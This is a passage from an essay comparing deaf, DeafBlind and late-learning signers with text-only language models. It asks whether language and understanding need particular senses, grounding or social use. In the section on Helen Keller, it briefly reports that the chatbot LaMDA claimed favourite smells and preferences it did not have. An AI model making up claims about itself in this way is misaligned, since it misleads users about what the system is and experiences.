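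The late signers did not appear to understand the words any less well than native signers. They found the words just as familiar, did as well on two reading tasks, and judged which words were related in much the same way. The effect may extend beyond this one area, since the researchers could not show that it was stronger there than in other language areas. Early language also affects much else, including memory and the ability to reason about what other people think, and these might in turn affect how the brain organises meaning.

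Wang and colleagues cite studies that found thinner cortex in a left temporal language area of late learners, and differences in their left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres. This bundle develops normally in deaf people who sign from early in life, so it seems to need early language but not sound.

Early signing does not remove every effect of deafness. In *Unraveling the impact of congenital deafness on individual brain organization*, Amaral, Wang and colleagues measured how closely activity in the hearing areas rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. In most of the areas where the groups differed, including language areas, deaf people varied from one another more than twice as much as hearing people did. Native signers also varied more than hearing people. Learning language late made a smaller difference, confined to four small areas, and native signers varied more in two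 of them. This variability may partly explain why deaf signers of Polish Sign Language differed so widely in which side of the brain they used.

### Children with no language to copy

Deaf children who can't use the language around them often invent gestures to communicate with their families, a system researchers call homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have studied it since the 1970s, at first in American children whose hearing parents did not sign. The children combined gestures in fairly regular orders, often putting the gesture for an object before the gesture for what someone did to it. Their mothers' gestures were less systematic, so the children had not simply copied them. Wang and colleagues note that homesigning children also make general statements about kinds of things, much as other children do.

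Homesign has limits, though. Goldin-Meadow and others tested Nicaraguan adults who had only homesign. These adults held jobs and handled money, but they often failed to show the exact number of objects in a set of more than three. The late signers in China had probably used some homesign as children too, and it had not prevented the differences in their brains.

In Nicaragua, homesigns grew into a full language. Deaf people there had little contact with one another until the late 1970s, when new special schools in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching spoken Spanish. Outside lessons, the children gestured to each other and began to share and standardise the signs they had used at home. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned this early form of signing and made it more systematic.

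Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek documented one of these changes in 2004. They asked signers of different generations to retell a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, which is how the event looks. Signers from the first generation often did the same. Later generations usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. The separate signs resemble the event less, but a signer can combine each with other signs to describe other events.

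The younger children had no more developed sign language from which to learn that habit. Researchers disagree about whether the children relied on an inborn capacity for grammar or on general abilities to learn and communicate. On either view, children can supply a surprising amount of linguistic structure themselves. But the language developed only when they had a community to use it in, and they always had a shared world to communicate about.

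### Language through touch

DeafBlind people often use tactile signing, in which they rest their hands on a signer's hands and follow the movements. Many grew up deaf, learned a visual sign language, and lost their sight later. Touch conveys handshape and movement fairly well, but it misses the grammatical information in signers' facial expressions.

Since about 2007, DeafBlind people in Seattle have developed Protactile, a way of communicating designed for touch from the start. A speaker can shape the listener's hand to represent an object, then press, trace or grip it to show what happens to the object. The listener can tap the speaker's arm or leg to show they are following. The linguists Terra Edwards and Diane Brentari argued in 2020 that Protactile has its own phonology, with conventions for how the speaker and listener use each of their four hands.

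Protactile is strong evidence that people can use language without sight or hearing. It also shows that a language's channel affects its form, since no visual sign language uses the listener's hands this way. But most of the people who developed it already knew ASL, so it doesn't show that a child can learn a first language by touch.

The best evidence on that question is old and comes from a few people. Laura Bridgman lost her sight and hearing at about age two, and Helen Keller at about 19 months. Both started to learn fingerspelling at around age seven. *Is it possible for a person to acquire a written language* (2016), a blog post, argues that both had a good command of language, and that the language they had learned by touch was more or less written English. In the 1980s, Carol Chomsky tested three DeafBlind adults who had also lost both senses in childhood and who followed speech by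 resting a hand on the speaker's face. She found that their English was very good.

Touch can therefore support a full language, even in someone who has seen and heard nothing since early childhood. It is less clear whether touch would have been enough from birth. Bridgman and Keller had heard speech for well over a year, which may have given them a start that many deaf children never get. They also had teachers who spent years spelling into their hands.

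### Learning English from print

In 2014, Robert Hoffmeister and Catherine Caldwell-Harris pointed out that hearing children learn to read a language they already speak, whereas many deaf children can't follow speech and have to learn English and reading at the same time.

*Theoretical underpinnings of acquiring English via print* (Caldwell-Harris, 2021) describes three stages that signing children pass through when nobody teaches them English as a second language. At first they match printed words to signs, often with help from parents who point to "cat" in a picture book and sign CAT. Progress can be quick, but children may think print is just written ASL.

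The matching then stops working. "Take the bus" confuses children who think it means to get possession of a bus. Words such as "of" have no simple equivalent in ASL, and the two languages' grammars differ. Many children do not get past this stage. Those who do come to see English as a separate language, and can use ASL to discuss how it works and to guess at new words from context.

Print is hard to learn from because it usually lacks the social clues that children rely on. Caldwell-Harris describes an experiment in which an adult told a toddler they were going to find "the gazzer", then picked up unfamiliar objects, frowning at each before finally looking delighted at one. Toddlers learned which object was the gazzer because they followed what the adult was trying to do. In another experiment, toddlers heard a new word while touching an object. They learned it if an adult in the room said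 it, but not if it came from a loudspeaker.

Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister (2022) argue in *Learning a second language via print* that people can't learn an unknown language from print unless they already know another language in which someone can explain it. They compare deaf children with students of Latin, who have a fluent first language and careful teaching and still mostly fail to learn it. Deaf children with no fluent language must work out both the words and the grammar without any explanation.

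Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister call this a logical necessity, which is too strong. They themselves list places where print comes with context, such as food packaging, picture books and signs on buildings. A child could learn "milk" from a carton without knowing any other language. It is much harder to see how a child could learn the difference between "has eaten" and "was eaten" that way, so their argument is more convincing for grammar than for common nouns.

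The evidence suggests that signing helps deaf people learn written English. In interviews, deaf adults who read well said that they had learned by translating English into ASL. Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister also describe a study of 517 deaf pupils aged 7 to 18, in which scores on two tests of ASL vocabulary correlated with knowledge of English grammar at 0.62 and 0.65. Knowledge of ASL grammar predicted knowledge of English grammar among both weak and strong readers. In *Sign Language Ability in Young Deaf Signers Predicts Comprehension of Written Sentences*, Andrew, Hoshooley and Joanisse (2014) similarly found that, among 51 young signers, those who signed better understood English sentences better and had less trouble identifying individual words.

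These are correlations, and pupils who sign well may also have had better schools or more helpful parents. Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister rightly raise this kind of objection to studies that found better reading among deaf children who speak than among those who sign, since children with more usable hearing are more likely to be in the speaking group. The objection also applies to their own evidence. Mayberry's comparisons are more persuasive because they found a benefit from early language in both directions.

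### Do readers need the sounds of a language?

Bochner and Bochner (2009), in *A limitation on reading as a source of linguistic input*, offer a different explanation of why print is so hard for deaf learners. They argue that writing represents speech, so readers can learn a language from it only as far as they can turn it into the sounds or mouth movements of a spoken language. A hearing student of Latin can do this using the sounds of English, but a deaf signer often can't, and on their view fluency in ASL does not make up for this.

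They cite evidence that deaf people who read well tend to use information about speech sounds, and that the typical deaf 18-year-old in the United States read at about the level of a hearing nine- or ten-year-old. They add that deaf children in China have similar trouble reading, even though Chinese characters represent sound much less directly than an alphabet does.

The Chinese evidence doesn't favour their explanation over its rival. Many deaf children in China also grow up without an early sign language, so Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister would expect them to struggle too. If anything, trouble with a script that depends less on sound suggests that sounding out words is not the main problem.

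It is also unclear whether knowledge of sounds makes deaf people better readers or results from learning English well. Caldwell-Harris cites work by Mayberry and others in which good deaf readers did not activate the sounds of words when recognising or recalling them. *Does early exposure to spoken and sign language affect reading fluency* reports that later research has mostly moved away from the idea that proficient readers need those sounds, though some researchers still defend it. Sounds probably help readers who have access to them, but the evidence does not show that reading is impossible without them.

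Some deaf people also read far better than the averages suggest. The deaf adults in MacSweeney's study had a mean reading age of about fifteen and a half. *Fingerspelling as a pathway to deaf children’s reading*, a review of the research, notes that deaf students can become skilled readers and writers even though they typically acquire spoken languages through print. These readers show that a person can learn a language well with little or no access to its sounds, although nearly all of them had some other language or partial access to speech.

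### Teaching infants written language first

A child who learned to read and write before knowing any other language would be a counter-example to Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister. In *The Writing System as a Native Language for the Deaf* (1984), the psycholinguist Danny Steinberg proposed that deaf children who have not learned speech or sign can link written words to objects and events just as hearing children link spoken words.

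Steinberg's textbook, *An Introduction to Psycholinguistics*, recommends teaching deaf children written language from infancy. Hearing parents already know how to read, so they can begin at once instead of spending years learning to sign. The book cites Alexander Graham Bell, who taught written language to a five-year-old deaf boy for two years with some success, and Steinberg's own studies with American and Japanese children aged one to three. However, it recommends teaching writing alongside sign and speech rather than relying on print alone.

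The longest trial of early written language comes from Kanazawa, Japan. Hashimoto, Notoya and colleagues, in *Long-term language abilities of subjects with hearing impairment*, followed 30 people who had started training at a median age of 21 months. At six, before starting school, 24 could read at or above first-year level. Years later, 24 had verbal IQ scores of at least 80, and those who had read better at six tended to have higher scores. Notoya, Suzuki and colleagues, in *Academic Achievement of Hearing-Impaired Children Trained by Written language-Auditory Method*, found that deaf infants understood signs and written words sooner than speech.

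These results are impressive for very young deaf children, and they make it hard to argue that a child must be fluent in another form of language before learning written words. But the children learned signs, speech and writing together, most could hear a fair amount with hearing aids or implants, and the study had no comparison group. It shows that infants can learn from print as one of several sources, but not whether print alone could be enough.

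There seems to be no well-documented case of a child who learned a full first language from print alone. Testing this deliberately would be unethical, because a child who failed to learn that way would go without a usable language during the years when having one matters most.

### How a model's training differs

A text-only model appears to be in the position that Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister consider hopeless for a child, since it learns from print and has no other language in which anyone can explain that print. Yet such models write fluent, grammatical English. This shows that text contains enough information for some kind of learner to pick up most of a language's grammar without help, though it does not refute an argument about people. The difficulty for children must therefore come partly from how people learn and from how little text they read.

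Language models train on far more text than a deaf student could read. A student who reads for an hour every day at 200 words a minute reads about 4.4 million words a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on around 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words, which would take this student more than 50,000 years to read. DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on almost fifty times as many tokens.

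Quantity explains only part of the difference, because models can learn a good deal of grammar from much less text. In a research competition called the BabyLM Challenge, teams train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by early adolescence. The better models do well on tests of English grammar. The student would still need about 23 years to read that many words.

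Language models and deaf readers also learn very differently. A model learns by predicting billions of tokens, whereas a deaf reader asks what a word means, gets an explanation in ASL, and may remember it after one or two examples. When a parent points to "soup" on a tin and signs EAT SOUP, the child already knows what soup is and what the parent is trying to do. Deaf readers have always had more than text to learn from, so their success can't show that text is enough for understanding.

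Language deprivation does not show that a text-only model must fail, either. Deprived children miss language while their brains are developing, whereas a model receives language throughout its training. The model lacks nearly everything that homesigning children do have, including a body, a family and things to communicate about.

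## From signers to text-only models: the arguments for and against

No one seems to have published an argument that uses evidence from signers to draw conclusions about text-only models. The nearest argument starts from Helen Keller. *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) quotes an article in which Keller wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle breeze. LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the time, had similarly named a spring shower as one of its favourite smells. On this view, Keller, who could not see colours, and LaMDA, which could not smell, both drew on other people's experience through language.

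Keller's case is less like LaMDA's than it looks, because she could connect colour words to things she knew through other senses, such as cheeks she had touched and breezes she had felt, whereas LaMDA could connect its words for smells only to other words. Agüera y Arcas also concedes that LaMDA was "bullshitting" about its favourite things, because Google had trained it to give sensible, specific answers and it had no preferences.

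Other writers start from people who lack a sense or an experience. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* applies evidence about what people know without sensory experience to the debate over language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a text-trained model to a person born blind, who can learn from language what animals look like and differs from sighted people mainly on colour.

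Sign languages themselves come up mostly when someone complains that research on language models ignores them. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer the commentator Tripp, who objected that this research leaves out signing and whatever else is missing from large collections of text. They accept much of this, but say their case for studying the models would also apply to models trained on signing.

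### What signing adds to the case for models

Sign languages use neither the voice nor hearing, so Hockett was wrong to treat these as defining features of language. The lack of a voice is therefore no more an objection to a text-only model than to a deaf signer.

But few critics of language models rely on that objection. Signing is more useful for supporting a further claim, that knowing a language means knowing its structure rather than any particular signal. If people can learn grammar from sounds or from hand movements, perhaps a computer can learn it from text.

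There is some evidence that people carry structure across to a new signal. The essay *talk is cheap* describes how speakers judged doubled forms in an unfamiliar channel. They preferred doubling when it signalled a regular change in meaning, as a plural ending does, but not when it was only part of a word's form. Their judgements also depended on the grammar of the language they spoke.

Futrell and Mahowald similarly argue that a model that learns from strings of words can represent more than strings, just as people who learn a language from sound come to know more than sounds. They describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions. Early networks learned a rule based on word order, but when other researchers used the same data with a more realistic training objective, the networks learned a rule based on sentence structure.

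*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concluded that models have substantial knowledge of grammar, "at least in English". The qualification matters because English has a written form that preserves most of its grammar, while sign languages have no widely used written form. The languages that inspire this argument are therefore among those that text represents worst. Recordings of signing are also scarce. Yin and colleagues report that in 2021 the largest collection of continuous signing held 1,150 hours, of which 50 were public, while some collections of recorded speech held 50,000 hours.

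Even for English, the argument from structure supports claims about grammar better than claims about meaning. People who think text-only models can also have meaning usually rely on arguments that don't draw on sign language.

### Meaning from the links between words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. People understand "justice" and "wit" without being able to point to either, and they understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists.

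According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its links with other concepts. The postage stamp is an example. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell stamps that existed only online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its links with payment, letters and delivery. The theory also fits the equation *f* = *ma*, which many people understand although they can't say what force or mass ultimately is.

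Text could teach these links because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result from 1980, which shows that a single series of measurements can sometimes reveal the shape of a system with many dimensions. One version of the method takes a measured quantity *x* and treats its values at several moments as the coordinates of a point:

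(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …),

where τ is a fixed delay. As time passes, these points trace out a shape that can match the behaviour of the whole system. Text might similarly be a thin record from which a learner can recover much of the thinking behind it. This is only an analogy, since the mathematics applies under strict conditions and nobody has shown that text meets them. But it does show that a poor-looking record can contain more than one would guess.

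Piantadosi and Hill make an argument close to the inference from signers. They see no reason to think that a system with only one sense has a meaningless world, even if more senses would enrich it.

A network of links between words may still not determine what the words refer to. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a model's training text, the model would learn the same links with the two labels swapped, and nothing inside it would show which side was which. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that reference is only one optional part of a concept's role, so the model would still know a good deal about left and right. That seems correct, but it implies that the model is missing something. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even theories that base meaning on inference need some interaction with the world.

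### Words that come with a history

A text-only model's words might be linked to the world through the people who wrote its training text. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask readers to imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing, but when a student named Luke sends the same sentence by text message, he has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano.

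Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. Yet the message is about Peano, because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". In philosophy, the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

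A model's training text has this kind of history too. If people have always used "left" for the left side, that history could settle what the word refers to, even though the links between words can't. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience does not stop its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to a language community as Luke does.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to brainwaves. Izzy somehow learns to use it and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy's words refer to things outside. Izzy is much more like a text-only model than any deaf signer is, but no such person has ever existed. Izzy also has a human brain and wants to get out, which may be why people are willing to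 accept the messages as meaningful.

Reference may require an intention, so it matters whether a model can want anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that externalism doesn't remove this requirement. A speaker can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, but the intention is still necessary. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some very light intention to follow the community's usage may be necessary, and say it is hard to tell whether models have one.

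Their argument is convincing against the claim that words can't refer without experience. It does less to show that models understand, because a speaker can refer to someone while understanding almost nothing about him, as Luke does with Peano.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines the argument that language models have no genuine thought because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. Chalmers rejects the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or mental imagery.

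The idea of a mind that can think without sensing dates back at least to the eleventh century, when Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel even his own limbs, who would still know that he existed. Chalmers imagines an AI system without senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Since this seems conceivable, Chalmers treats it as possible unless someone can show that thinking depends on sensing. One view is that it does, because sensory experience forms part of every concept, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two".

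A text-only model is more like what Chalmers calls a "pure thinker/talker", which can take in and produce language as well as think. It could learn about Barack Obama from sentences about where he came from and when he was president, much as a newspaper reader might. Chalmers adds that receiving text might count as a sense, if a sense is any way of getting input from outside.

Chalmers accepts that a thinker/talker could use the word "red" sensibly without fully grasping it. It would also not fully grasp walking, dancing and probably space as people experience it, although it could understand space mathematically. He also accepts that it couldn't use "this" or "that" for an object in view, which signers can do with great precision. Yin and colleagues describe how a signer can mean "that cup" by making the sign for "cup" with one hand while pointing at the cup with the other. A thinker/talker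 could follow only by taking "that cup" to mean whichever cup the other person had in mind.

Many philosophers doubt that everything people can conceive of is possible. Even if pure thinkers are possible, a network trained to predict text may not be one. Chalmers claims only to have answered one objection, and he seems to be right, at least for abstract thought.

Chalmers doesn't base any of this on deaf or DeafBlind people. Keller still had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think.

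### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument against text-only models is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

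The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks B to try it and give an opinion. The octopus has never seen coconuts or rope, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus can't offer anything useful.

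Bender and Koller define their terms in a way that matters for signing. Linguistic form is anything observable about language, including marks on a page, bytes in a computer and movements of the body. A footnote adds that in sign languages these are mainly movements of the hands and face. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them to do:

M ⊆ E × I.

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs that match an expression with its intent. Understanding an expression *e* means working out the intent *i* behind it. Someone who signs a request to open the window instead of speaking it changes *e* but not *i*. The octopus's problem is that it receives many examples of *e* but none of *i*.

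Bender and Koller already count signing as language, so the example of deaf signers doesn't answer their argument. An octopus that watched film of two people signing in front of a blank wall would have much the same problem. It might do slightly better, because some classifier constructions resemble the events they describe.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, and may know a good deal else. They say Bender and Koller assume, rather than show, that reference is the key to meaning. This criticism is only partly fair, because Bender and Koller allow for intents about abstract or imaginary things, so words like "justice" are no great problem for them. But they do define meaning so that it must involve something outside language, and anyone who rejects that definition can reject the conclusion.

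Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they asked GPT-2, an early model, what to do about the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice in such situations. Futrell and Mahowald think the best models now converse so well that it is hard to maintain that these models don't understand language at all.

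Bender and Koller could defend their argument in two ways. The first is that the octopus heard only two people chatting, while a model has been trained on survival guides, but they also say that no amount of form would be enough. The second is that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But it could instead learn general patterns that also work for new messages, and models' success makes the memorisation claim look like the weakest part of their argument.

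The other defence is that modern models receive more than form. Bender and Koller accept that labelled examples can teach some meaning. They also accept that software tests can give a learner partial grounding in a programming language, if it can recognise them, because the tests show what a program should do. DeepSeek trained R1 partly by rewarding programs that passed tests, so by Bender and Koller's standard, R1 may have learned some of what code means. This defence protects their principle but makes it apply less to the models people use.

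Better performance also doesn't prove that a model recovers anyone's intent. A useful reply about the bear is evidence of understanding if we judge understanding by what a system can do, but it won't persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a link to real bears.

### Words defined by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made an earlier version of this objection in 1990. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, but each definition leads only to more unknown words. The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad called it, is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who interpret its output.

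People can learn some words without experiencing the things they name. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are, for example, can learn "zebra" from a description. A reader may also have to look up the words in a definition, then the words in those definitions. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that this process ends once the reader knows enough of the defining words, and examines how many that takes. But people must learn some words without definitions, and Harnad thinks they do so by seeing, handling and sorting the things those words name.

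In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad applies this argument to ChatGPT and concludes that it lacks direct grounding and does not understand. Its performance is still surprising, and Harnad suspects that language at such a scale has regularities that partly make up for the lack of grounding. On this view, a system would have to do more than match people in conversation. A robot that also matched them in dealing with physical things would be a better candidate for understanding. Harnad adds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that even such a robot's behaviour could not show whether it had that feeling.

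Harnad's theory does not require grounding to come through hearing, so it applies to Deaf signers too. They see and handle the things they sign about, and DeafBlind signers also handle them.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, in Searle's view, adding cameras and microphones would not produce understanding, because they would supply "just more Chinese". If Searle is right, a text-only model and a robot with cameras fail to understand for the same reason, and evidence about which senses people need is irrelevant. Harnad disagrees about robots, because he sees sensing and acting as physical processes and not just rule-following.

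It is also unclear how well Harnad's symbol grounding problem applies to neural networks. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was addressing older AI systems that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle meant his criticism to cover neural networks as well. A model's vectors carry information about how words relate, which a dictionary's symbols don't, but this solves the problem only if relations between words are enough to give them meaning.

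*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they learn from text that people have already given meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen start from much the same fact but reach a conclusion more favorable to the models. They ask whether the models' words refer, while *A Categorical Analysis* asks whether the model itself has connected those words to anything. The words could refer even if the model has made no such connection.

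The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy make a less sweeping objection. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, text-trained models can match people's judgements of which words are similar, but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. Knowing that "cup" and "mug" are similar is different from choosing which word to use when asking for the object on the table. Piantadosi and Hill agree that models need to improve in many of these areas. The dispute is partly about whether a model without perception has a limited grasp of meaning or none.

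### Language as something people do

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued in 2024 that this whole debate treats language too much as something a data set could contain. In their view, language is a way of acting with other people. Human language users have bodies, take part in shared activities, and have something at stake when communication goes wrong. Birhane and McGann think models have none of this and that no amount of text could supply it.

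Signing fits Birhane and McGann's account well, since much of it never appears in a text corpus. In Protactile, which works by touch, speaker and listener build words together with their hands. If anything, language looks more bodily in these cases than in print. A person could accept everything the brain studies show about language's independence from any one sense and still agree with Birhane and McGann.

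Bender and Koller cite evidence that children need interaction with other people to learn language. English-learning infants picked up sound distinctions from a Mandarin speaker who played with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This evidence is about infants, though, and models have learned grammar without such interaction.

*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) suggests that much everyday speech works without symbols that refer to things, because people use words to get things done. That weakens Harnad's demand that each basic word be linked to an object. But it also makes social practice more important, and text-only models don't take part in any during pretraining.

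Futrell and Mahowald concede that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, with no wish to communicate. They see this as a limit of one training method. Models that work as agents may have to achieve goals and respond to what users say, which would bring them closer to ordinary language use. Birhane and McGann would probably answer that a model still has nothing at stake. No test seems likely to settle this, since the two sides partly disagree about what should count as using a language.

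### From "without each" to "without any"

The evidence from signers and other people can seem to imply that language needs no sensory channel at all. Deaf people have language without hearing, and blind people have it without sight, so perhaps a language user can do without every sense. That reasoning fails, and writing it in symbols shows why. Let L(p) mean that person *p* has linguistic competence, and H(p, c) mean that *p* has channel *c*. The evidence at best supports

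∀c ∃p [L(p) ∧ ¬H(p, c)].

In words, for each channel, someone is competent without it. The conclusion would have to be

∃p [L(p) ∧ ∀c ¬H(p, c)],

which means that someone is competent without any channel. The first statement allows a different person for each channel, while the second needs one person who lacks them all. Imagine a world that contains only a deaf signer and a blind speaker, with sight and hearing as the only channels. The first statement would be true and the second false. People can likewise live without bread, or without rice, or without any other particular food, but not without food.

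DeafBlind signers come closer to having no sensory channel for language, since they lack both sight and hearing, but they use touch. Each of them has some channel left, so no number of these cases provides an example of a person with none.

The version of step two set out at the beginning avoids this mistake because it is limited to the claim that having no ears, eyes or voice does not by itself rule out language or understanding. A DeafBlind person who signs and does not speak has language and understands it, which proves this. But a text-only model also lacks touch, a body and a childhood among other people. The claim removes one reason to doubt that the model has language or understanding, but it doesn't address these other differences.

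### What carries language, and what language is about

The inference has a second gap, which is that a sense can both carry language and give access to the things language is about. A deaf signer sees both the sign CUP and the cup itself. Someone who loses hearing loses one channel for language and some knowledge of sounds, but keeps most other ways of knowing the world.

A text-only model is in nearly the opposite position. It has a carrier for language, since it takes in and produces text, but its only access to cups is through what people have written about them.

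| | What carries language | Perception of the world | Action | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing speaker | Sound and voice, with help from the speaker's face | All the senses | Whole body | Usually from birth |
| Deaf signer | Sight, hands and face | All the senses except hearing | Whole body | From birth with signing parents, often later otherwise |
| DeafBlind signer | Touch and hands | Touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses | Whole body | Yes, through physical contact |
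| Text-only model | Tokens in and out | None, only descriptions | None in pretraining; later it may run programs | None in pretraining; later it exchanges text with users |

The three people differ greatly in the first column, less in the second, and hardly at all in the third. All of them take part in conversation, though some deaf people start late. The model differs from all three in every column, most sharply in perception and action. Studies of signers compare people who differ mainly in what carries language, while the argument about models is mostly about the other columns.

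Two hypotheses about understanding make the problem clearer. One says that a learner needs only some carrier for language and a suitable way of learning from it. The other says that the learner also needs contact with the world outside language. Call them H₁ and H₂, and let E be the evidence from signers. Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

Everyone in these studies had a carrier and contact with the world, so both hypotheses predict that fluent signers understand language. The fraction in square brackets that contains E is therefore about 1, so the evidence should barely change anyone's view of which hypothesis is right.

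The evidence counts somewhat against demanding versions of H₂. DeafBlind people show that understanding doesn't require sight or hearing, so anyone who thinks it requires perception must accept that touch and the other remaining senses can be enough. A defender of models might argue that if so little perception is enough, perhaps none is necessary. That is a fair reason to take H₁ seriously. But some perception may still be necessary even if a little is enough, just as people can survive on little food but not without any.

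Text-only models are better evidence about grammar than signers are, because the models learned it without contact with the world. The disagreement is now mostly about understanding.

The last two cells of the model's row also contain more than they did in 2020. Bender and Koller count computer file systems among the things people can talk about. A text-only model that runs a command, reads the error message and tries again has some contact with a file system, even though all of it arrives as text, but it still has none with cups. Whether the model understands may therefore depend on the topic.

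### The objections that remain

The evidence from signers removes the objection that a model can't have language because it has no voice or hearing, and it makes any theory that ties language to one sense hard to defend. Together with the DeafBlind cases, it also removes the objection that a model can't understand because it can't see or hear.

The evidence from signers does not answer Harnad's demand for some direct link to the world, or Bender and Koller's point that a model never observes what people mean to do with words. Nor does it answer doubts about whether a model intends anything, takes part in a shared life or has feelings. These objections rest on features that every signer has and text-only models appear to lack. Replies to them have to come from elsewhere, such as externalism or conceptual role theory.

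None of this shows that text-only models lack understanding, because an argument can fail even though its conclusion is true. Every known human language user has a body and at least one sense, but this is also weak evidence that all language users need them. The examples all come from one species, and people could not have survived without a body and senses, whether or not language requires them.

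*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, conducted before the current generation of models. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should not settle the question by thought experiments alone, and should examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

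## Whether the brain's language system is where understanding happens

Even if language is independent of channel, the brain system that signers and speakers share may not be what understands it. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that spoken, written and signed input all first pass through one language system, which builds only an approximate meaning. In their view, understanding the input deeply requires the brain to send this meaning on to other systems, including those people use to think about minds, objects and places. They call this exportation.

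One of their examples is "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader can work out who did what to what and stop there. A reader who wonders whether the man scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together has built a model of the scene, which the sentence alone doesn't supply.

### Shallow and deep understanding

In shallow understanding, a person recognises the words, works out how they fit together, and combines them into a representation that is similar for paraphrases and translations of the same sentence. Casto and colleagues argue that the language system builds this representation only from patterns in how people use language.

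Deep understanding adds a mental model of the people, objects, places and events described, and may also draw on memories, general knowledge or imagery. Shallow understanding may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a doctor's receptionist or half-listening to a spouse complain about work.

Casto and colleagues think early language models such as GPT-2 are the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019 and trained it only on text. The model wrote fluent English but was poor at using it for anything, as its useless advice about the bear suggests.

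### The evidence that the language system is shallow

The brain's language areas respond about as strongly to a grammatical but absurd sentence, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", as to an ordinary one, such as "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". Casto and colleagues conclude, partly from this evidence, that knowledge of the world does not constrain the meanings these areas build. They think this is useful because people also use language to say surprising or false things. A listener has to be able to take in the claim that owls have no eyeballs before deciding whether to believe it.

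Equal average responses are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they can hide different patterns of activity that might carry information about plausibility. There is also contrary evidence from the scanning study of German Sign Language, where nonsensical sentences produced extra activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus. That activity could come from neighbouring areas that respond to any mental effort, since averaging across people blurs them together with the language areas. Researchers could check by locating the language areas in each signer first.

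The other main evidence is that people can lose much of their language and still think. *Large Language Models* (2023) mentions people with aphasia who can compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what others are thinking. The stroke patients who learned signs after losing most of their English fit this pattern, and so does WL, who could still mime.

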